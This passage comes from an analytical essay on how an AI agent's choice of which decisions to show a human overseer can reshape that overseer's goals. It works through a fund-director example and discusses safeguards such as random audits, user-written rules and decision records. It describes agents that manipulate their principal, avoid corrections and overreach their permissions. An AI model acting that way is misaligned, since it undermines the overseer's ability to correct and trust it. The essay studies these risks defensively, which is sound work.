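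Influence can be objectionable even if no one intends it. Klenk looks at a design's function, which is the effect that explains why the design is the way it is. When a website makes subscriptions hard to cancel, the design's function is to keep customers, whether or not any particular employee intended that. Purely accidental influence doesn't count, so the shuffled queue is not objectionable. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, an earlier post in the same series, also excludes accidental influence.

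The main question is then what the unsure agent's selection is for. If its function is only to get the right decision on doubtful files, the change in the director's goal is an accident. But suppose the developer tried several rules and kept this one because directors corrected the agent least when it used that rule, as in the earlier example of the 100 funds. The rule is then in use because it makes directors agree with the agent. On a natural reading of Klenk's account, changing what directors want has become part of the rule's function, although nobody planned it. Showing the same ten files could then be manipulative in one product and harmless in another, depending on why the developer kept the rule.

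Klenk suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. At the fund, an agent with that purpose would surely have shown the director some families who had lost their papers. But Klenk admits that he still has to specify what revealing reasons involves, and that his account may label too much software manipulative, because few programs select what to display mainly to help people see reasons.

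### Four criteria in place of one

Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They describe four features that a definition might use: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They find a problem with each:

- A system could by sheer luck behave manipulatively without an incentive, and one with an incentive may never learn to act on it.
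- Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a system's intent. Without it, a definition might cover harm that a system does once, by accident, while trying out different actions.
- Covertness is probably necessary, in their view. Someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who knows about it and does not accept it has been coerced.
- Deciding which changes are harmful means making political and moral judgments.

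They illustrate the problem with harm using a program that learns how to order maths exercises. The program has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't. Some researchers have proposed counting any deliberate influence as manipulation. That definition would include this program, even though a student might have asked for this kind of help. The program is much like the teacher in the first case.

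They also suggest that a search engine may be coercing a user who depends on it if it hides results to serve its own ends. The chief of staff treats the minister in a similar way. But "coercion" doesn't fit the minister's case well, because they describe a coerced person as aware of the influence, and the minister isn't.

The table summarizes how the accounts apply to the four cases.

| Account | Teacher | Chief of staff | Unsure agent | Shuffled queue |
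|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that targets a weakness | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Departure from the influencer's ideals | Not manipulation | Manipulation if he thinks the letters matter | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Indifference to reasons | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on the function of the rule | Not manipulation |
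| Four criteria | Incentive and intent, but little covertness and no harm | All four, if the change is harmful | Partly covert; incentive depends on training; harm disputed | Covert; harm disputed |

### When nobody intends the change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways philosophers can treat algorithms that influence people without humanlike intent. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that algorithms don't manipulate anyone. We could say that they manipulate in a looser sense. Or we could call an algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

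The last of these suits the unsure agent best, because it gives the director someone to complain to. A developer who has never considered how seeing suspicious files for a year affects a director may be careless, but is much less to blame than one who watched a hundred directors grow stricter and kept the rule because corrections fell.

It may not matter much whether we call the result manipulation. Anne Barnhill, who has her own definition of manipulation, argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify what worries people about an influence and ask whether that is a problem. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of a relationship. This explains the difference between the teacher and the chief of staff better than whether the influence is hidden. Students go to a teacher partly so that she will shape their judgment. A minister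 employs a chief of staff to carry out the minister's aims and pass on necessary information, and has not asked him to decide how much the minister should care about homeless families.

The director's agreement with her agent resembles the minister's arrangement. She delegated 990 decisions a month, but not the question of how much hardship a strict rule is worth. If the agent settles that question through its choice of which decisions to show her, it exceeds what she delegated, even if unintentionally. This is objectionable even if her new goal is no worse than her old one.

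### If every selection influences her

A developer might reply that the director has no grounds for complaint, because someone has to choose the ten applications and any choice will have some influence on her goals. Defenders of nudging have used this argument. A nudge, as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the word, is a deliberate, mild influence on people's decisions that is meant to help them choose better. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If they can't avoid influencing people, the argument goes, they do nothing wrong by choosing the direction of that influence.

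The argument also applies to true and useful information. Nutrition labels contain only facts, but they may lead shoppers to choose food more for health than for taste. The agent's selection can similarly affect how the director weighs fraud against need.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. A rival for the same job is standing by the door, and Jones deliberately bumps him off the train just as the door closes, so that he will be late. Jones wronged his rival even though some bumping was inevitable.

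This is a good answer to the chief of staff, who might say he has to leave something out of the minister's folder. It doesn't address the unsure agent, which is more like an ordinary passenger who stumbles. But passengers could also have a complaint against the railway company. If the company could prevent most of the bumping by adding a carriage at little cost and chose not to, it couldn't excuse itself by saying that trains always involve some contact.

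Even if every rule has some influence, as the inevitability argument claims, it doesn't follow that all rules are equally objectionable. Suppose the fund can choose between two agents, both of which would make the director somewhat stricter. The first follows a written threshold that the fund sets and the director can read, and it keeps every refused application for two years. The second follows a rule that no one can state and deletes refused applications after a month, and its vendor earns a bonus for each decision the director approves. The agents differ in at least three ways that matter to the director.

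- *Who benefits.* The vendor profits if she comes to agree with its agent. Nobody profits from her change of mind under the written threshold, though it may still be a change for the worse.
- *Whether she can inspect the rule.* If she can read the threshold, she can learn that it favours suspicious files and allow for that. The unstated rule gives her nothing to allow for.
- *Whether she can undo the effect.* If she begins to doubt her strictness in December, she can go back to the refused families from March. With the other agent, those files have gone, and so have most of the cases that might have changed her mind back.

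The inevitability argument is partly right, because the agent's influence alone doesn't justify a complaint from the director. She has to identify another arrangement that the fund could have used and explain why it would have been better. The definition of steering also always compares one rule with another. If the fund had shuffled the files for a good reason and had no better order available, she would have little to complain about, though she might still want to reconsider the family from the fire.

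### Asking her before or after the change

A further question is whether the new goal itself is acceptable. An obvious way to find out is to ask the person who now has it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users of recommender systems afterwards whether they approve of a change in themselves. If the director looks back in December and says she is glad to have become stricter, objecting may seem presumptuous.

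This standard relies on the judgment of someone who has already been changed. A director who has become strict will usually think she was too soft before, and one who has become lenient will usually think she was too harsh. Suppose two rules for choosing which decisions to show her in January would lead to different goals by December, and she would approve of either change once it had happened. Both rules pass, so the standard gives no reason to prefer either. An agent could give her any goal and still pass, as long as holding that goal led her to approve of the change.

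Asking people afterwards whether they endorse a change can still expose some bad ones, because people do regret how they have changed. The director's answer is more informative if she first learns how the change came about. She might withdraw her approval on hearing that 80 per cent of the files she read showed signs of fraud, compared with 4 per cent of the whole pile. But if she still wants strict rules after learning this, her answer may only show how thoroughly the files have changed her.

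Asking beforehand avoids this circle. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of asking someone how much time she would want to spend on Facebook next month. A person could also ask a recommender to get her interested in mathematics. The teacher's students gave similar consent when they enrolled. But the director's January goal may itself come from whatever she happened to read in earlier years, and using it to veto later changes could stop her from learning anything. This is the problem with serving only a person's initial goal, one of the eight notions of alignment described earlier.

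She may also be unable to judge the change in advance. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand, and that some also change what they value. A director who has never read a file like that of the family from the fire may not know what she would be agreeing to. The paper also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes how people nevertheless work towards values they don't yet fully understand. A student may take a music course because she suspects there is more to the music than she can hear yet. She can't endorse the taste she will end up with, but she can endorse trying to acquire it. Similarly, the director could agree in January to a way of choosing cases without knowing what it will lead her to think.

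Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI safety, similarly distinguishes between legitimate and illegitimate value change. She judges a change more by how it comes about, and especially by whether the person helps direct it, than by which values the person ends up with. Suppose one director suspects that she has grown too harsh, asks for fifty hardship files and becomes lenient. Another becomes equally lenient because her agent happened to send her fifty such files. Both now want the same thing, but only the first helped direct the change. Many cases remain unclear, however, because even the first director's suspicion may have come from something the agent showed her.

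Ji uses three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit that help with this grey area. Someone *opts* when she faces a major change and takes it up as her own. She *converts* when something coerces her into new values, overriding her agency. She *drifts* when inertia or routine carries her into a new life. The terms describe how the change happens, not how good it is, and someone who drifts may be happy with the result. Ji worries that AI systems can make conversion or drift look like opting. Ji's examples, such as choosing a career, are much larger than a view about paperwork, and the argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment. But it fits the director quite well, because she makes ten decisions a month and feels in charge of the fund, though nobody has ever asked her whether the fund should become stricter.

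### Seeing more of the cases

Another standard asks whether the director's new goal would survive wider experience. Suppose the strict director and her lenient copy both go on to read the same broad set of cases, *Y*. If the strict director is still strict afterwards, so that

*f(g₁, Y) = g₁*,

her goal at least does not depend on what the agent left out. If the two copies also reach the same goal, the original selection has done no lasting damage. This applies the logic of the convergence test to a single person's goal.

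The standard has a clear advantage over endorsement because it tests her goal against cases instead of relying only on her word. It would probably count the chief of staff's conduct as objectionable, since the chief of staff fears that the minister will change his mind if he reads the letters. But on the construction view, the two copies may still have different goals after reading everything, and then the standard can't be used to determine which goal is acceptable.

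Somebody also has to decide what belongs in *Y*. As with a random draw, weighting every application equally gives a different sample from weighting every dollar equally. Even complete exposure may not be ideal, because a director who read all 1,000 applications every month might become too exhausted to respond to hardship. Convergence can't be sufficient on its own, because effective indoctrination also leads people with different starting points to the same conclusion.

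### Limits on the whole path of change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine several standards. They accept that AI systems will always influence people's preferences, but draw the opposite conclusion from the inevitability argument. Because designers can't avoid influencing people, they are responsible for how they do it. Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions on the path a person's preferences take over time:

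1. *Inner coherence.* The system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. *Reflective endorsement.* At the end, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. *Bounded influence.* Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
4. *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
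5. *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement is circular in the same way as before, because it depends on the preferences the director holds at the end of the year. Suppose the agent refuses all 60 urgent families every month. If it shows her a random sample and she stays lenient, she ends the year regretting 720 refusals, but if it makes her strict, she regrets none. The agent can therefore satisfy the condition by changing her preferences, without paying any more families. Inner coherence has a similar weakness. A strict rule conflicts with her wish to help people in need, but the conflict also disappears if she comes to care less about need.

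Bounded influence doesn't rely on her final opinion. Let *θₜ* be her preferences at time *t*, *π* the system's way of acting and *π₀* the baseline. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between her expected preferences under each,

*Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])*,

and set one limit on its total over the whole period and another on its size at any one time.

In the earlier example of the 100 funds, the measured influence depends heavily on the baseline. If a lenient director scores 0 and a strict one scores 1, the fraud-heavy rule has a total influence over the year of about 8.7, out of a possible 12, relative to random selection. The total is zero if the baseline is the fraud filter the fund already had. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context. For an educational program, it might be what a human tutor would have done.

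The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. Suppose a director's score would have stayed at 0.5 under the baseline, and an agent has an equal chance of moving it to 0 or to 1. Her expected score is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, even though she is certain to end up at one extreme. A shuffled queue could also have zero measured influence for this reason.

Epistemic integrity is the condition least open to these tricks, since the agent can't meet it by changing what the director values. If she knows at the start that about 4 per cent of applications are suspicious, an agent that leads her to believe the figure is 80 per cent has violated it. But the condition covers only factual errors, so an agent could satisfy it by reporting the correct percentages while never showing her a family affected by a fire. The empowerment condition fills part of this gap.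 Under it, an agent that is unsure whether she is strict or lenient should keep both possibilities open, for instance by treating her first refusal as provisional.

Kanwal and Tran present the five conditions as one possible set and leave others to choose the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline. They also acknowledge that comparison with a baseline of no intervention can protect bad preferences, including discriminatory ones. Suppose the director begins with a prejudice against applicants from one neighbourhood, and a random sample would not change it. An agent that showed her honest applications from there might change her preferences enough to break the limit on influence. Whether the agent should be allowed to do this depends on whether losing the prejudice is an improvement, which can't be determined by measuring how far her preferences have moved.

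## Ways to limit the influence, and their costs

The fund can change how applications reach its director without first deciding which goals would be good for her to have. But she has time for only ten applications a month, so any safeguard that shows her a new kind of application displaces another one.

### Random draws

The simplest change is to select some or all of the decisions the principal sees at random from everything the agent decided, instead of letting the agent choose them. A separate program should make the draws so that the agent cannot influence them. The agent then cannot keep any kind of application entirely out of the principal's view. The draws also include decisions the agent was confident about, which the principal would never see if the agent escalated only those it doubted.

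If a kind of case makes up a share *p* of the pile, one draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one, she needs

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

draws, rounded up.

| Share of the pile | Chance that ten draws include none | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | Time at ten a month |
|---|---|---|---|
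| 20% | 11% | 14 | 2 months |
| 6% | 54% | 49 | 5 months |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 2½ years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 25 years |

Urgent families make up 6 per cent of the fund's pile. Even if random draws filled all ten monthly places, the director would see no urgent families in more than half of months. Seeing one may not be enough to change her view. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least five, she would need 150 draws, which would take fifteen months.

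The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all its own cases, and it mostly picks those that raise legal questions on which the regional appeal courts disagree. *The Lottery Docket* (Epps and Ortman, 2018) proposes adding 20 to 40 cases a year, drawn at random from those courts' final judgments, to give the justices a better idea of how the law works in ordinary disputes.

Two of their other arguments also apply to agents. If the circuit courts all agree on a mistaken answer, there is no disagreement to attract the Supreme Court's attention. The fund's agent can likewise be confident in a mistaken refusal. Circuit judges can also often tell when a case has no prospect of review, and they can make review less likely, for instance by resolving an awkward question in an unpublished opinion. A lottery gives every judgment some chance of review. Under a similar lottery, an agent that had learned to avoid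 corrections could not count on escaping them for any type of decision.

Epps and Ortman accept that a few dozen cases would not give the justices a complete picture. By the formula above, even 40 draws have a 95 per cent chance of including a given kind of case only if it makes up at least 7.2 per cent of judgments. They also worry that the justices might approve the lottery cases without examining them seriously. Similarly, a director who has just opened eight routine files may not read the ninth closely. Their plan is only a proposal, so no results show whether justices would learn from it.

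If the agent writes the summaries, its wording still influences how the director sees the randomly drawn applications. She could read the original files instead, but that takes longer.

### Samples from each kind

The fund could instead reserve places for each kind of application, such as four for routine ones, three for urgent need and three for suspected fraud. The director would then read 36 urgent applications a year, compared with about seven if all ten places were filled at random and one or two under the original rule. The sample would still be unrepresentative, but she would know each file's chance of being selected and could weight it by the inverse of that chance. Each routine file would stand for 225 applications, each urgent one for 20 and each suspicious one for about 13.

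But someone has to define the kinds. Epps and Ortman face this problem when they consider weighting their lottery to reflect the work of trial courts. In the year to June 2016, property crimes made up 14.3 per cent of new federal criminal cases but 12.6 per cent of new criminal appeals, so a weighted lottery would draw them more often. But health-care fraud, a type of property crime, was slightly over-represented among the appeals, so a lottery with finer categories would draw it less often. Epps and Ortman point out that whoever set the weights would have significant political power, and they take no position on whether the court should use them.

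The same thing can happen at the fund. Suppose 240 of the routine applicants have also forgotten some minor document, and the agent files them with the 60 urgent families under "incomplete". Three draws from this category would include no urgent family about half the time, and even then an auditor would find that the agent had filled every reserved place correctly.

People can reserve places only for kinds of cases they have already thought of. The director would discover some kinds only by seeing them, much as the practitioners added criteria while they graded. A few unrestricted random draws can find such cases, but no faster than the table shows.

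### Varied order and contrasting pairs

Once the ten files have arrived, their order can still affect her verdicts. Telling her to think harder is unlikely to help much, since it did not reduce order effects among philosophers. Shuffling the files prevents the agent from putting three forgeries before the urgent family every month, but the forgeries may still come first by chance.

An unlucky order does the most damage if the agent stores the resulting verdict as a standing instruction. The fund could therefore require a second, matching verdict first. Some weeks later, the director would judge a similar application in a different place in the queue, with a summary that began differently. If her two answers disagreed, the agent would have to keep asking her about such applications. Each instruction would take up two places in the queue, and the check would miss a view that she had formed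 from an early case and still held.

Contrasting pairs help to separate features that usually occur together. If missing papers usually come with odd bank details, comparing two applications that differ only in their bank details would help the director find out which feature makes her want to refuse. But judging cases together can push people towards principles that are easy to state, so the choice of pairs is another way to influence her. She could judge each application alone first and then compare them. If her verdict changed, she would know that the comparison had affected it, though not which verdict to trust. Nobody appears to have tested either procedure on people who supervise agents.

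### Rules written by the principal

The director could write the surfacing rule herself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested something close to this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

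One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), they told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

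| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked about 15 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of questions but did not reliably save time.

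Careless rules accounted for very little of the overreach in this group. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then said yes more often than the other groups did.

The study does not explain why. People with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the approval rates are not strictly comparable. But that difference cannot fully explain the result, because the group also blocked less overreach in total. They may have relaxed because they had already set some limits. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, so people may have approved actions they would refuse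 in real life.

Every action in the script that involved private information was overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked all of these actions without blocking any legitimate ones. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". As Yan points out, they did not know what cases the rule would cover, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

A surfacing rule is hard to write in advance if people partly learn or form what they want by judging cases. The director has to write hers before she has seen the cases she would need to know what to include. On her first day, she might ask to see suspected fraud and any payment above $10,000. She would leave out applications from families who lost their papers in a fire, because she has never read one. If she asks to see everything, she has to review the thousand decisions she wanted to delegate.

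Participants also sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they said how they wanted an assistant to handle some of the actions. In 56 instances, a participant had said "never" about an overreach action but later received a question about it under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those the participant approved it. They may have learned something from the details, or they may have given in because a plausible request was in front of them.

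Yan suggests showing people representative actions before they choose a rule. This would help, but somebody has to choose the actions, and the director's first rule would depend on that choice. Choosing them at random would be reasonable. She could read 49 random applications, write a rule, and revise it after reading another 49.

### A record that both can edit

To revise her rules, the director needs to know what she has already decided. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a programming assistant around a record of this kind. It works in five steps:

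1. The programmer types in a goal, such as controlling who can see a paper submitted to a conference.
2. The agent asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time. One might be whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Each comes with reasons for both answers and links to the relevant code.
3. The answers go into a list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can change or withdraw any of them, and can add decisions that the agent did not ask about.
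4. The agent writes tests to check whether the finished program respects each decision.
5. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, the agent writes the program.

Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code, a leading coding agent, for another. Both tools ran on the same model. The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine said it raised considerations they had not thought of.

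Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described what their programs did. With Aporia, an average of 4.7 per cent of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1 per cent with Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and its order, Kasibatla and colleagues estimate that conflicts were 79 per cent less likely with Aporia. The reduction calculated from the simple averages is smaller, at about 61 per cent. Seven programmers voiced doubts about their designs when describing them after using Claude Code, but none did after using Aporia.

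A similar record at the fund would show the director standing instructions she had forgotten. An entry might read: "Refuse if there is no proof of address. Decided in January, after one application. Used 719 times since." She could cancel the instruction, or the fund could have it expire after three months unless she renewed it. She would then have a chance to notice if the agent was turning one answer into a year of refusals.

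But the agent still chooses what to ask. Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a valuable question, and that some people simply clicked "yes". The questions could also influence the answers. One programmer would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because the agent pointed out that the existing code already had such a limit. That may have been sensible, but a director could likewise accept a strict rule about papers because her agent had already been applying it.

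Aporia's evaluation measured how well people understood their programs, not whether their goals changed. A programmer who adopts a policy because the agent raised it can still describe that policy accurately. Writing decisions down may also make people commit to them too early, and three participants had trouble changing direction partway through. The record also has to stay short, because participants used the list of decisions but often ignored the detailed tests.

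### Someone else chooses the cases

Another option is to have a second agent choose the questions, which Aporia and the fund's agent now choose themselves. Sheff (2019), in *I Choose, You Decide*, proposes a similar division for the Supreme Court, with one group of judges selecting the cases and another deciding them. The idea comes from sharing a cake fairly by having one person cut it and the other choose a piece. If the two groups had different political views, the selectors would hold back cases in which they expected a ruling they strongly opposed. The most divisive questions would then be left to ordinary politics.

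This depends on the two groups disagreeing, which Sheff admits is hard to arrange. It also works by keeping cases away from the people who decide. A court that does not take a case leaves the wider legal question open, whereas at the fund, the director's agent settles any application she does not see.

Having a second agent choose which cases the director sees would still help, because an agent with no stake in her approval has no incentive to choose cases that raise it. But if both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same families, and the second agent's choices will influence her even if it gains nothing from them.

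The fund could also use two selectors, one to look for refusals that the director might overturn and the other to look for payments she might overturn, with each filling five places. She would then hear from both sides, as a court does. However, each selector would score better if her views moved towards its side, so the arrangement would balance two incentives to influence her without removing either.

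A less demanding safeguard is a monthly report on the applications she did not see. She might learn from it that the agent refused 60 families in urgent need, all because of missing papers, and showed her none of them. This would correct her mistaken belief that most applicants are suspect and give her a reason to ask for some of those files. However, a number is unlikely to affect her the way the family's own account of the fire would, and the agent can hide a group by giving it a vague label.

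She also has to be able to trust the report. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted the summaries that agents wrote of their own work and preferred records of what the agents had observably done. The fund's report should therefore come from its payment records. Yan and colleagues also built a tool that displays records of an agent's actions and lets users correct the agent at a particular step. The tool turns these corrections into reusable instructions, so the fund would need to review those instructions as well.

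### Dividing up ten places

The safeguards must share the same ten places. Suppose the fund gives four to suspicious files, three to random draws, two to urgent families and one to a repeat of an earlier case. The director would see about 26 urgent families a year. Her 36 random draws would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one case of any other kind that made up 6 per cent of the pile, but only a 30 per cent chance if that kind made up 1 per cent.

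In exchange, she would read about four fewer suspicious files a month. If 40 per cent of those claims are false and she would have caught every false one, the fund would pay 1.6 more false claims a month, or about $1,600 at $1,000 each. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how she weighs fraud against need, and the selection of files may have changed that goal.

Epps and Ortman accept that their lottery would take time from other cases, but argue that the Supreme Court has time to spare. It heard about 80 cases a year in the decade to 2015, compared with more than 150 a year in the 1980s. A director who delegated because she was overwhelmed has no spare time. Reading reports and reviewing old instructions would also take time, even though neither uses one of the ten places. If she responds by approving everything quickly, the fund will gain little from the safeguards despite the time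 they take.

### The case for unusual cases

Making her sample more typical could also leave her with fewer cases that help her work out what she wants. Nine out of ten random applications are routine, and a strict director would pay them as readily as a lenient one. She can learn from them what the fund's work is like, but she rarely has to choose between need and honesty. She could learn more about what she wants from one family with no papers and a moving story that might be false than from fifty routine files. Teachers choose hard or extreme examples for this reason.

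The model of a consumer who learns her tastes from what a provider offers supports part of this view. In that model, she learns fastest when she experiences every good equally, even if some are rare in the shops. By that standard, a sample that shows decisions in proportion to how often they occur contains far too many common cases and too few rare ones.

Lawyers make a related argument for percolation, which means letting several lower courts consider a question before the Supreme Court takes it up. By then, the justices have the best arguments on both sides, whereas a case picked at random may raise the question before anyone has thought it through. Epps and Ortman take this objection seriously, but reply that later courts often follow the first one, so waiting may add little. Meanwhile, people can suffer for years under a mistaken rule.

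The argument for showing unusual cases is persuasive when the director wants to work out how much need should count. It is much weaker when she wants to know how common fraud is, but she can get that figure from a report without using any of her ten places. She could then use most of the places for instructive cases and fill a few at random to catch what the selector has overlooked. No experiment appears to have compared what principals learn from typical and deliberately unusual cases, so the best mixture is unknown.

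Whoever chooses the unusual cases still influences the director, and as with the most informative questions, that influence may be greatest where she has most to learn. A rare case is also not necessarily instructive. The eight suspicious applications she reads each month are rare in the pile, but all in the same way. A more instructive set might include applications about a real fire and an invented one, each with and without papers.
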